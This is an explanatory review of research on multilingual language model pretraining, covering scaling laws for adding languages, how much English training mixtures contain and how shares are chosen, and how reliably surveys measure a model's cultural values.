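Developers planning a model need to know how much larger it must be to cover more languages without getting worse at the ones it has. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated this from 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The runs used MADLAD-400, a web corpus in more than 400 languages. For the question of coverage, they trained on varying numbers of languages with equal shares for each, and fitted this scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and its training data:

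L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The model's loss in one language |
| L∞ | The loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text |
| K | Number of training languages |
| N | Number of parameters |
| D | Training tokens in the language in question |
| A, B | Constants that set the size of the two terms |
| α, β | How quickly loss falls as N and D grow (this α is unrelated to the sampling exponent) |
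| φ | How the need for parameters changes with the number of languages; fitted value 0.11 |
| ψ | How the need for text in each language changes with the number of languages; fitted value −0.04 |

The first fraction is the loss due to limited model size, and it grows with each added language because φ is positive (capacity dilution). The second is the loss due to limited text, which shrinks with each added language because ψ is negative (transfer). Both effects are mild. Going from 1 language to 100, with the same model size and the same text per language, multiplies the first fraction by 1.66 and the second by 0.83.

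To find the cost of expansion, suppose a developer multiplies the number of languages by r and wants the loss in each to stay the same. One way is to keep each fraction constant:

- The number of parameters must grow by r^(φ/α).
- The tokens in each language change by r^(ψ/β).
- The total number of tokens, which is K times the amount per language, grows by r^(1 + ψ/β).

With the fitted values, training on four times as many languages takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the tokens. For example, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 25 languages and 500 billion tokens would need 2.8 billion parameters and 1,370 billion tokens to cover 100 languages. Each language would then have 13.7 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, about 32% less, and transfer between languages would compensate for the reduction.

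Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 3.84. Training four separate 25-language models would multiply it by 4, so by this law joint training saves very little compute. It saves more storage, because one model of 2.8 billion parameters replaces four of 2 billion.

Longpre and colleagues also found that increasing model size reduced the penalty more than adding text did. Their formula explains at least 87% of the variation in the results, but it leaves out the harm that repeating text can do. If every language had an equal share of the training data, a language with little available text, such as Yoruba, would need a great deal of repetition.

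For each of eight languages, Longpre and colleagues trained one model from scratch on that language alone and continued training another from a multilingual model. The multilingual start was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few languages have that much text in mC4; even Chinese falls well short.

### Which languages help which

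The formula treats all added languages alike, although Chang and colleagues had found that similar languages help more. *ATLAS* includes a table of transfer between every pair of 38 languages. To score a pair, the researchers trained a model on the target language alone and recorded its loss after 42 billion tokens. They then trained a model on equal amounts of both languages and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss in the target language.

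If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, the other language has neither helped nor hurt, and the score is zero. The score is positive if the model needs fewer tokens and negative if it needs more. The researchers measured 80 language pairs this way, using models with 2 billion parameters, and estimated the rest from other training results.

In the main version of the table, English is among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 target languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and, surprisingly, Hebrew for 11. Closely related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay, help each other considerably, but most pairs do not. The average score is −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so a typical pair interferes slightly even when the script is the same.

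How much one language helps another does not predict how much it is helped in return. The correlation across all pairs is −0.11, although pairs that share both a script and a family, such as French and Spanish, tend to help each other more equally. English generally helps other languages more than they help it. Longpre and colleagues compared training on one language with training on many, and the extra compute that multilingual training needed to reach a given loss was greatest for English.

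The studies differ on why some language pairs work better together. In *ATLAS*, a shared script matters more than a shared language family. Chang and colleagues found that grammatical similarity explained 24% of the variation in their results, and geography and shared vocabulary added only 2 percentage points. Languages with the same script often have similar grammar too, so neither correlation establishes the cause.

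These scores measure only how well a model predicts text, so they can't show whether transfer from English carries opinions along with grammar and facts.

### How much English can a mixture hold?

English text might help a model learn other languages, but it could still harm performance in them by taking up too much of the training. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on mC4 text in 30 languages. The study varied the English share from 0 to 100% and divided the rest among the other languages using a sampling temperature of 3.3.

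In one series of models, the training data was fixed at 100 billion tokens, so adding English meant removing text in other languages. The loss in those languages was fairly stable up to about 40% English and rose from about 50%. In the other series, English was added to a fixed 90 billion tokens of non-English text. The loss in other languages hardly changed, even when English made up 60% of the data (135 billion of 225 billion tokens).

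The second series is the better test of whether English itself does harm, since the other languages keep all their text. At these sizes, English seems to do very little harm, but it doesn't seem to help much either, since adding 135 billion tokens of it left loss on the other languages about the same. In the first series, going from no English to 40% removed two-fifths of the other languages' text. Loss on those languages held steady, perhaps because English made up for the missing text, or because loss changes slowly with the amount of text.

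A larger share of English did not lower benchmark scores in other languages in either series. Similarly, Chung and colleagues found that cutting English to about 1% of the training text barely lowered English scores. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how much English a model was trained on.

Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether English is the best language to train alongside a particular group of languages. They trained models on mostly Slavic languages, together with English, Russian or both. English and Russian worked about equally well when they made up no more than half of the mixture. Beyond that, when the other languages had little text left, Russian was slightly better. Combining the two gave the lowest loss. In separate experiments, they introduced English or a few large languages first and the rest later. This changed the course of training, but the smaller languages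 ended with about the same loss.

### From 25 languages to 400

Foroutan and colleagues then increased the number of languages directly. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and divided the rest among the 25 to 400 largest languages in the web corpus FineWeb2. They did this once in the languages' natural proportions and once with a temperature of 3.3. The table shows the loss in English.

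| Languages | Natural proportions | Temperature of 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

With natural proportions, the model was no worse at English with 400 languages than with 25, and its performance in the other languages was also stable. With temperature sampling, loss rose by 0.03 in English and by up to 0.1 in other languages. A rise of 0.1 means the model's probability for the correct next token is about 10% lower on average. The increases under temperature sampling were smaller when the researchers kept the amount of text in the existing languages constant while adding new ones, so part of the increase came from training on less text in the existing languages.

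They conclude that the curse comes from models' limited capacity, which also affects single-language models, and from sampling that gives too much weight to noisy text in small languages. They do not consider the number of languages the main problem.

This seems to contradict *ATLAS*, whose law implies that going from 25 to 400 languages raises the size term by 36%, but the studies add languages in different proportions. *ATLAS* gives every language the same share, so going from 25 to 400 languages cuts each share from 4% to 0.25%, and the new languages take up nearly 94% of the training. In natural proportions, the new languages get almost nothing. A hundred languages the size of Yoruba would make up less than 0.1% of mC4. So little new data is unlikely to make a model much worse at the old languages, but it is probably also too little for the model to learn the new ones well.

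In the temperature-sampling runs, which fall between these extremes, Foroutan and colleagues did see losses grow with the number of languages, so the results agree to that extent. They differ more on the cause. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the increase to poor-quality text, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Temperature sampling also repeats small corpora more often and shifts training away from larger languages that may help English. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because Longpre and colleagues found a penalty in a corpus whose creators had put particular effort into cleaning each language.

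The studies also hold different things constant. The *ATLAS* law separates the number of languages from the amount of text in each, so it can describe what happens when total training grows as languages are added. Foroutan and colleagues kept the total at 100 billion tokens in most of their runs. Their result is useful to a developer who wants to add hundreds of small languages to a mostly English model with little extra training, while the *ATLAS* law is more useful to one who wants the model to work equally well in all of them.

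In Foroutan and colleagues' experiments, models trained in natural proportions scored about 50% on benchmarks and those trained with temperature sampling about 43%, although both had the same amount of English. The researchers attribute the advantage to transfer from large related languages such as German and French. The result remains puzzling, because with 25 languages the temperature-sampled model had a slightly lower English loss, so the other model's higher score can't be due to better prediction of English.

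### More capacity without more computation

If capacity is the limit, a model could store more parameters and use only some of them at a time. A mixture-of-experts model does this by replacing part of each layer with several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks which expert processes each token. Adding experts adds parameters but hardly changes the computation per token. In X-MOD, developers assign modules to languages in advance, whereas the router learns during training how to assign tokens to experts.

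Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, tested whether a mixture-of-experts design reduces the harm from adding languages. They trained 64 configurations with 1 to 32 experts, 1 to 200 languages and 93 to 590 million active parameters (those used for each token). All the multilingual mixtures used a sampling exponent of 0.3. For the main comparison, they measured how much the loss on 12 languages rose when they trained on 200 languages instead of just those 12, keeping the number of tokens in each language the same.

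The loss rose by 0.080 in an ordinary model, which has a single expert. It rose by 0.065 with 4 experts, 0.032 with 16 and 0.014 with 32, which is 83% less than in the ordinary model. Repeating the comparison for one model size with different random starting points gave reductions of 84%, 83% and 66%, so the exact figure is uncertain but the effect is consistent. Results on tasks were mixed. Extra experts helped more with 200 languages than with 12 on a test of grammar, but less on two tests of choosing the right continuation of a text.

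The timing of the penalty also fits the pattern in the small models of Chang and colleagues. In the largest configurations, training on 200 languages at first gave a lower loss in the original 12 than training on those 12 alone. This advantage became a penalty as training continued, though the change took about 2.7 times as much compute with 32 experts as with one. A short experiment can therefore miss a penalty that appears in a longer one. This might be another reason Foroutan and colleagues saw so little harm, since their 3-billion-parameter models trained on only about 33 tokens per parameter.

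Dag and colleagues also calculated that a model with 32 experts needs 1.92 times the compute to expand from 50 languages to 200 while keeping the same average loss on the original 50. The *ATLAS* law gives 3.84 times for the same expansion. The experts may explain part of the difference, but the sampling also matters. With a sampling exponent of 0.3, the 150 new languages take up roughly 43% of the training tokens, compared with 75% if every language had an equal share.

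Even when the average had recovered, 32 of the original 50 languages were still worse off than before. Large improvements in some languages had offset smaller losses in the majority. A configuration that left none of the 50 worse off needed 2.32 times the original compute.

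## How much of current models' training text is English, and how is the share chosen?

Foroutan, Longpre and their colleagues published the language mixtures they chose for their experiments, but developers of the best-known models rarely document theirs in full, according to *MEXA* (2024), a study of how English-centered models perform in other languages. The published figures range from under 6% English to over 92%, and many are harder to interpret than they look.

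### What developers have disclosed

| Model | Year | English share of pretraining text | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | Over 92% | |
| mT5 (Google) | 2020 | 5.7% | Share after sampling; 46% of pages in the corpus |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 2023 | 89.7% | Part of the remainder is code |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | "The majority" | No figure |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | At most about 92% | About 8% of tokens are non-English; the rest includes code and mathematics |
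| EuroLLM-9B | 2025 | 50%, later 32.5% | Changes between training phases |
| Apertus | 2025 | At most about 60% | About 40% is non-English text |

*MEXA* reports, citing the developers' papers, that the training text for both GPT-3 and Llama 2 was roughly nine-tenths English. Two European projects have since used a much smaller share of English. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) describes a model with half its first-phase tokens in English, and *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model family trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. But both teams set out to serve many languages, so their choices are weak evidence about what commercial developers now do.

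OpenAI was less specific about the share of English in GPT-4's training data than in GPT-3's. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it wrote that "the majority of pretraining data and our alignment data is in English" (quoted in Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024, *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*), which could mean 55% or 95%.

When the language shares of a model's training text are missing, researchers who want to relate the model's behavior to that text need a substitute. Kazemi and colleagues used each language's share of the world's websites, which can be far from the real mixture. English's share of Llama 2's training text was about twice its share of Common Crawl, while sampling made its share of mT5's training text much smaller.

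### English on the web

About 42% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, and English speakers make up 18% of the world's population, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). English may make up a smaller share of the web as a whole. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites for it to crawl.

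The archive's statistics also count only one language per page. CLD2, the language detector, identifies up to three, but Common Crawl counts only the first one it returns. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counted mixed pages separately. Among pages with at least 500 characters of main text in the August 2026 crawl, 35.9% were only in English, 37.3% only in other languages and 25.0% bilingual. If the bilingual pages all combine English with another language, as the other two categories imply, then about 61% of pages contain some English. So 36%, 42% and 61% are all defensible figures for the archive's English share.

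Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the pages in the same crawl contain text that a language model wrote or revised, with a higher share among English pages than others. They corrected the output of AI-text detectors for false alarms and misses, using pages from before 2022 to estimate the false alarms. They point out that earlier models now influence the style and norms of later ones through the web. For a study of values, model-written text weakens the link between a page's language and the people who speak it.

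### Why a stated share can mislead

English's percentage depends on what else the total includes. In *ShapleyLaw*, a study of how to choose mixtures, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures that imitated Common Crawl's proportions. English made up 61% of the mixture with ten languages and 74% with five.

A language's share also depends on the unit, as the mC4 counts showed, and token counts change with the tokenizer. Kazemi and colleagues report that the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o reduced one Hindi sample from 90 tokens to 31, while English text needed only 1.1 times fewer tokens. Suppose a corpus is 10% Hindi and 90% English by the old tokenizer's count. If those ratios held throughout, the same text would be 4% Hindi by the new count.

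Code and mathematics complicate the total further, and the mixture may change during training. EuroLLM-9B is an example of both. The last column below leaves out code and mathematics.

| Phase | English | Other languages | Code and mathematics | English as a share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 53% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 60.5% | 7% | 35% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 44.5% | 23% | 42% |

English has the same nominal share in the second and third phases, but in the third it makes up noticeably more of the text that isn't code or mathematics, because the extra code and mathematics displaced other languages. An average over the whole run would hide this increase and treat all phases as equally important, which may be wrong. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which describes a larger model, sorted its web text into three quality tiers and used the best tier last, on the assumption that text seen late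 in training matters more than its volume suggests.

They also trained on parallel text, which pairs passages with their translations into or out of English. Each pair adds text in two languages, but both versions have the same content. In the later phases, the parallel text included whole documents from the proceedings of the European Parliament. A model trained on the Finnish translation of an Irish member's speech learns Finnish from text that expresses the Irish member's opinions.

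The pretraining share excludes post-training data, which may have a higher share of English. OpenAI's statement about GPT-4 also covers alignment data, and the same report says the company's safety measures were mostly designed and tested in English "with a US-centric point of view". The Apertus team used post-training data in 149 languages, which is unusually many but still less than a tenth of the number in its pretraining corpus.

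Downloads from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share datasets, suggest a similar skew toward English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* found that English-only datasets accounted for 79% of all downloads up to December 2025, but 68% of those in November 2025 alone. This evidence is indirect because the downloads cover datasets for every purpose and uploaders label the languages themselves.

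### Choosing shares by predicted loss

Temperature sampling and UniMax set each language's share based on the amount of text available. In a newer approach, researchers train many small models on different language mixtures, fit a formula that predicts loss from the mixture, and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, did this for 23 languages, which they grouped into five families: Germanic, Romance, Slavic, Indic and Sino-Tibetan (only Chinese). They trained more than 100 models and fitted this law for each family i:

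L_i = L_i* · p_i^(−γ_i)

Here p_i is the family's share of the training text, and L_i* is the loss on that family if it made up all of the text. L_i* falls as the model and the training run grow. The exponent γ_i measures how steeply the family's loss rises as its share shrinks. It ranges from 0.068 for Germanic to 0.131 for Indic, so halving the share raises the loss by about 5% for Germanic and 9.5% for Indic.

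The quantity to minimize is the sum of the families' losses, each multiplied by a weight w_i that the developer chooses. The solution follows in three steps:

1. At the best mixture, moving a little training from one family to another can't lower the total, so a small increase in share must be worth the same in every family.
2. For family i, that worth is w_i · L_i* · γ_i · p_i^(−γ_i − 1). Because γ_i is small, this is close to w_i · L_i* · γ_i / p_i.
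3. Setting these equal makes each share p_i roughly proportional to w_i · L_i* · γ_i.

The choice of weights strongly affects each language family's share. With equal weights in their smallest model, He and colleagues' method gave Germanic 23% of the training text and Indic 12%. But Indic text already has a low loss, partly because of how the tokenizer splits it, so improvements there barely change an unweighted sum of the losses. When they divided each family's loss by L_i* to correct for this, Germanic fell to 13% and Indic rose to 30%. The right weights depend on whom the developer wants to serve, so optimization alone can't determine them.

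Loss improved only slightly. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the corrected sum was 5.904, compared with 5.946 for equal shares and 5.970 for a sampling exponent of 0.5. Most of the improvement over equal shares came from Indic languages, while Germanic and Romance languages did slightly worse. Shares calculated from models with 85 million parameters still worked best at 1.2 billion, which may be the more useful result because the search then takes much less compute.

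### Setting a share for each language

He and colleagues' law assumes that a language family's loss depends only on that family's share of the training text. When they held Romance text constant and varied the balance of Germanic and Slavic, the Romance loss barely changed. Cao and colleagues found a clear exception. They trained two models on text that was half Chinese, with nearly all the rest Spanish for one and Japanese for the other. The model trained with Japanese predicted Chinese much better, probably because the two languages share so much written vocabulary. The law sets a share only for Germanic as a whole, not for English, so He and colleagues divided the Germanic share by ordinary sampling.

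ShapleyLaw replaces the family's share with a sum over all languages, each weighted by how much it helps the language in question. The weights are based on the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing credit among team members. To find how much Japanese helps Chinese, one would train a model on every combination of the other languages, with and without Japanese, and average the reductions in Chinese loss. For ten languages, that would require training 1,023 models, so Cao and colleagues used an approximation that needs only one training run.

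They then trained models with 243 million parameters on 100 billion tokens to compare ways of choosing the mixture. They minimized the loss summed over ten languages, with equal weights.

| Method | English share | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|
| ShapleyLaw | 26.0% | 24.108 |
| Equal shares | 10.0% | 24.440 |
| Sampling exponent of 0.5 | 13.2% | 24.683 |
| He and colleagues' family law | 14.1% | 24.749 |
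| *ATLAS* | 1.5% | 25.353 |
| Common Crawl proportions | 61.4% | 25.491 |

Training on ShapleyLaw's mixture gave a loss 1.4% lower than training on equal shares of each language, the best of the alternatives. The mixture gave French and Spanish only 1.5% each, presumably because English and German text already helps with both. The two earlier scaling laws did worse than equal shares. However, Cao and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and each method's inventors might have applied it differently.

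Cao and colleagues found a very different mixture when they optimized for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. The mixture with the highest average accuracy across English, French, Spanish, German and Croatian was 95.7% English and 4% Croatian, with almost nothing else. It scored 0.356, compared with 0.355 for a mixture with 90% English and 0.343 for equal shares, so raising the English share from 90% made almost no difference. Still, a developer who judged mixtures by this test alone would train an almost entirely English model and could describe the choice as optimal for five languages.

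*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), which examined adding text from a second language when the target language has little, also found that loss and benchmark scores diverged. Adding the second language was equivalent to having two to three times as much target-language text when measured by loss in the target language, and 2 to 13 times as much when measured by task accuracy. Cao and colleagues found that lower loss in a language went with higher accuracy in it, but the exact relationship may depend on what else is in the mixture. A second language could teach a model facts or reasoning that help it answer questions without making it much better at predicting text in the target language.

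### When the target language has little text

The laws of He and Cao do not account for repeated data, which is unavoidable for a language like Yoruba. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied repetition in more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main series, they limited German to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, to imitate a low-resource language, and mixed it with unlimited English. They minimized the loss in German alone.

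Their law counts the first pass over the German text in full and each later pass for less, up to a ceiling. It adds this "effective" German text to the English text, which never repeats, and predicts the loss from the total, with a small penalty that grows with German's share of the training. They find the share they recommend by trying many shares in the formula.

The best number of passes rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, far above the rule of thumb of about four when the whole corpus is repeated. The supply of new English text seems to delay memorization. With 50 million German tokens, about as many as mC4 has in Yoruba, the best German share was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. The larger model trained on about five times as much text, so both shares come to roughly 20 passes. The other 90 to 98% of the mixture was English.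 A developer who is only trying to make a model as good as possible in another language can therefore end up with an overwhelmingly English mixture.

Sedova and colleagues evaluated their law by wasted training, meaning how many fewer tokens a run with the ideal share would have needed to match the loss of a run with the recommended share. The median waste was 26% with their law and 88% with a law that ignored repetition. It was 31% with another law that accounts for repetition, so the improvement over the best alternative was modest. In the worst tenth of cases, the waste was at least 76% even with the new law.

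### Values in the objective

None of these three methods optimizes a measure of values. The methods from He et al. and Sedova et al. minimize prediction loss, and the one from Cao et al. adds only accuracy on HellaSwag. Any effect these mixtures have on a model's values is therefore a side effect. A model with lower loss on Swahili text should predict the opinions in it slightly better, but opinions are a small part of most text, and being able to predict them does not determine the model's default values.

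A developer could in principle add cultural values to the weighted sum. That would require a formula that predicts survey answers from the mixture, and fitting one would mean training many models on different mixtures and asking them the same questions. In Cao and colleagues' ten-language comparison, a mixture with 10% English had a loss only 1.4% above that of the best mixture, which had 26% English, so a developer might be able to choose the English share for other reasons with a tolerable increase in loss.

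## How are a model's values measured, and how far can the results be trusted?

Researchers usually measure a model's values by giving it a survey written for people and comparing its answers with those of respondents in each country. A developer who wanted to consider values when choosing a language mixture would need such a measure, but small choices in the procedure can change the result considerably.

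### From survey questions to an answer distribution

Researchers begin by choosing questions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,556 questions from the WVS and the Global Attitudes surveys run by the American pollster Pew Research Center. *LLMs and Cultural Values* used 63, including ten WVS questions on which countries differ especially widely. Questions like these ten make differences between countries easier to detect, but also make them look larger than they are on a typical question.

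Measuring only a few values can mislead. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) grouped 65 countries by their scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of the six. The new groups matched the original ones little better than chance when few dimensions were used. A model that matches Swedes on religion may therefore not match them on work.

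Multilingual studies also need the questions translated. The WVS has official translations, but researchers still have to reword them as prompts. *LLMs and Cultural Values* used machine translation for the missing parts and had first-language speakers correct the results.

Researchers can get a model's answers from the text it writes or from the probabilities it computes for each possible next token, including the answer labels A, B, C and D. Durmus and colleagues use the probabilities, which takes a single run of the model, but many commercial developers don't release them. The most probable label can also differ from the answer the model writes, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites studies in which this happened more than half the time for some models.

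The alternative is to have the model write its answer many times and count the results. Answers vary because the software picks each token partly at random. The user controls the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature, which is unrelated to the temperature used to set the language mixture. *LLMs and Cultural Values* ran each prompt 12 times, including two runs at temperature zero. On average, 87% of the replies to a prompt were the same.

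### Comparing the model with a country

Both methods produce an answer distribution, the share of answers that fall on each option. Durmus and colleagues compare it with a country's distribution using one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no option in common. For a model's distribution P and a country's distribution Q, with M as the average of the two:

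similarity = 1 − √(½ Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂(Q(i)/M(i)))

The sums run over the answer options i, and an option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. In this invented example, the options run from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important).

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average answer | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 1.50 | 1 |
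| Country A | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 1.75 | 0.82 |
| Country B | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 2.90 | 0.39 |
| Country C | 80% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 1.50 | 0.55 |

For country A, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Average the two distributions, which gives 0.55, 0.30, 0.125 and 0.025.
2. Calculate the two sums, which are 0.043 for the model and 0.021 for the country.
3. Take half of each and add them, which gives 0.032.
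4. Take the square root, 0.18, and subtract it from 1.

Country C has the same average answer as the model, but 15% of its people choose an option the model never does. The average doesn't reflect this minority, so comparing averages would rank C closer to the model than A. The Jensen-Shannon measure, however, ignores the order of the options. If a model always answered "very important", a country where everyone chose the second option would score 0, and so would a country where everyone chose the fourth.

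Durmus and colleagues average the similarity over all questions, which can hide large differences on single ones. Their model was far more one-sided than the public in three countries when asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. It gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of people chose the economy in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

Other researchers place models on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, did this with ten survey questions, on subjects such as trust, God, abortion and national pride. They put each country's average answers on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of answers that capture most of the variation between countries. The two main sums, PC₁ and PC₂, give the coordinates:

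x = 1.81 · PC₁ + 0.38 and y = 1.61 · PC₂ − 0.01

The same calculation turns the model's answers into a point on the map, and the distance between that point and a country's measures how much the two differ. Because the calculation reduces ten answers to two numbers, models that answer individual questions differently can land on the same point.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* uses a third measure, the correlation between a model's scores and those of a country's respondents across questions. It is high if the model and the respondents tend to score high on the same questions and low on the same questions. A correlation ignores any constant gap, so a model that rated everything one point below the respondents could still correlate perfectly with them.

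These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much human populations differ. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compares pairs of countries by putting all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, squaring the difference between the two countries' average answers to each question, and averaging the squares. The result is 0.009 for the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

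By the same measure, Mistral 7B was 0.022 from American respondents when it gave reasons before answering and the software picked tokens partly at random. When the software always picked the most probable token, the distance was 0.188. Depending on these settings, the same model could look about as close to Americans as people in another Western country are, or further from them than Iranians are. Libovický found that a stable estimate required about 100 runs, while most earlier studies had used one to ten.

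### Order and wording

A model's answer often changes with the format of the question, even though it shouldn't. Khan and colleagues gave five large models 180 questions with four options each, then reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the same survey data.

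Part of the reason is that models favor certain labels or positions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which one model chose option A 35% of the time and option D 16% on a balanced set of questions. If A always stands for "very important", this bias looks like a strongly held value. The usual remedy is to ask each question with the options in every order and average the answers. *GYROval* also cites evidence that, for the same cost, changing the order makes results more reliable than repeating the question in one order.

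Their own benchmark nevertheless kept the answer options in a fixed order. A pilot had found no substantial effect of order, but they have no record of how large the pilot was. The option that counts toward the score came second in 129 of the 141 items where they could identify it automatically, so a model that tends to pick the second option would score high whatever its values.

A model's answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models with the Political Compass Test, which asks people how far they agree with 62 political and moral statements. Across ten nearly identical wordings of the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 statements and Mistral 7B on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked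 for its "view".

To judge whether such noise is too large, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt, and σ_culture is the standard deviation across the average answers of the 12 models tested. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). A friendlier or more combative tone in the instructions moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

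The signal in this ratio is the difference between models, not between countries. If all models gave similar answers, the ratio would be high even if those answers were far from what most people in the world say. A high ratio is therefore a good reason not to rank models on a question or match one to a particular country, but a large gap between models and a population can still be real.

The strongest evidence for consistency comes from *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), which used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to compare models' answers across rewordings, related questions, answer formats and four languages. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the 165 people tested, or more so. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 0.46 a complete reversal, people averaged 0.29 across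 related questions, and Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, averaged 0.19. Llama 3 scored near 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia, so a model's consistency on one subject is a poor guide to its consistency on another.

The comparison with people may overstate the models' relative consistency. Moore and colleagues used the models' probabilities but had only a single choice from each person, so a slight change could count as a complete reversal for a person but only a small shift for a model.

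Model size may explain some of the disagreement, since Röttger and colleagues tested rewording on GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter model. But the models in Khan and colleagues' study were among the largest of their time, and their answers still changed with the format. Nguyen and Ahmad also found GPT-4o noisier than GPT-4o-mini, with a ratio above 1 on six of ten questions, compared with two for the smaller model. Larger models' answers probably change less when a question is reworded than when its set of options changes.

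### Forced choices and free text

Real users seldom ask a chatbot to choose a number from 1 to 4. When Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the test's four options without requiring a choice, four of the models never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers was 76%. Of the 100 invalid answers the researchers examined, only 6% were refusals, while 63% gave arguments for both sides. Many studies avoid invalid answers by instructing the model to choose, but its answer then may not reflect what it would normally write.

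They also asked for free text, such as a blog post with a clear stance on the statement. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23, and neither model switched the other way on any statement. Free text is closer to ordinary use, but GPT-3.5's stance on 13 statements still changed with the kind of text requested.

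Leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent preference. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues asked it to compare lives in pairs of countries, it showed a ranking if it had to favor one side, but it chose "no preference" every time that option was available. The forced ranking is therefore poor evidence of a deep bias, although GPT-4o could still have a weak tendency that the neutral option hides.

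Some researchers replace survey questions with scenarios. Didenko and colleagues wrote 224, each with two defensible courses of action that reflect opposite ends of an Inglehart-Welzel axis. They varied the subject, the model's role (adviser or judge, for example), the language and the randomness setting. Scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the 20 models stayed broadly the same. Their benchmark can therefore show that one model is more secular than another, but not which country a model resembles, because no people have answered the scenarios.

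Scenario answers also seem less sensitive to wording. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompts changed answers to a values questionnaire by 9.3% on average, relative to their mean, and decisions in scenarios by 2.5%. But a stable answer may not predict behavior well. Didenko and colleagues cite two studies that found correlations of at most 0.3 between a model's stated values and its judgments or choices in related situations.

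### Neutral answers and refusals

A model that answers 5 out of 10 to every question can look well aligned with a country simply because that country's average answers are moderate. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for all countries were close together and near the middle of nearly every scale. The study therefore also takes into account how far a model's answers are from the global average.

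Refusals cause a different problem because they are concentrated on sensitive questions. Nguyen and Ahmad found that Llama 3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of 30 prompts, and that AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, always refused to rate national pride. These questions help separate countries on the map, so neither model could be placed on it. Replacing the missing answers with a neutral score would make the models look moderate on questions they had refused to answer.

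Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the results noisier. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the question's typical noise-to-signal ratio rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

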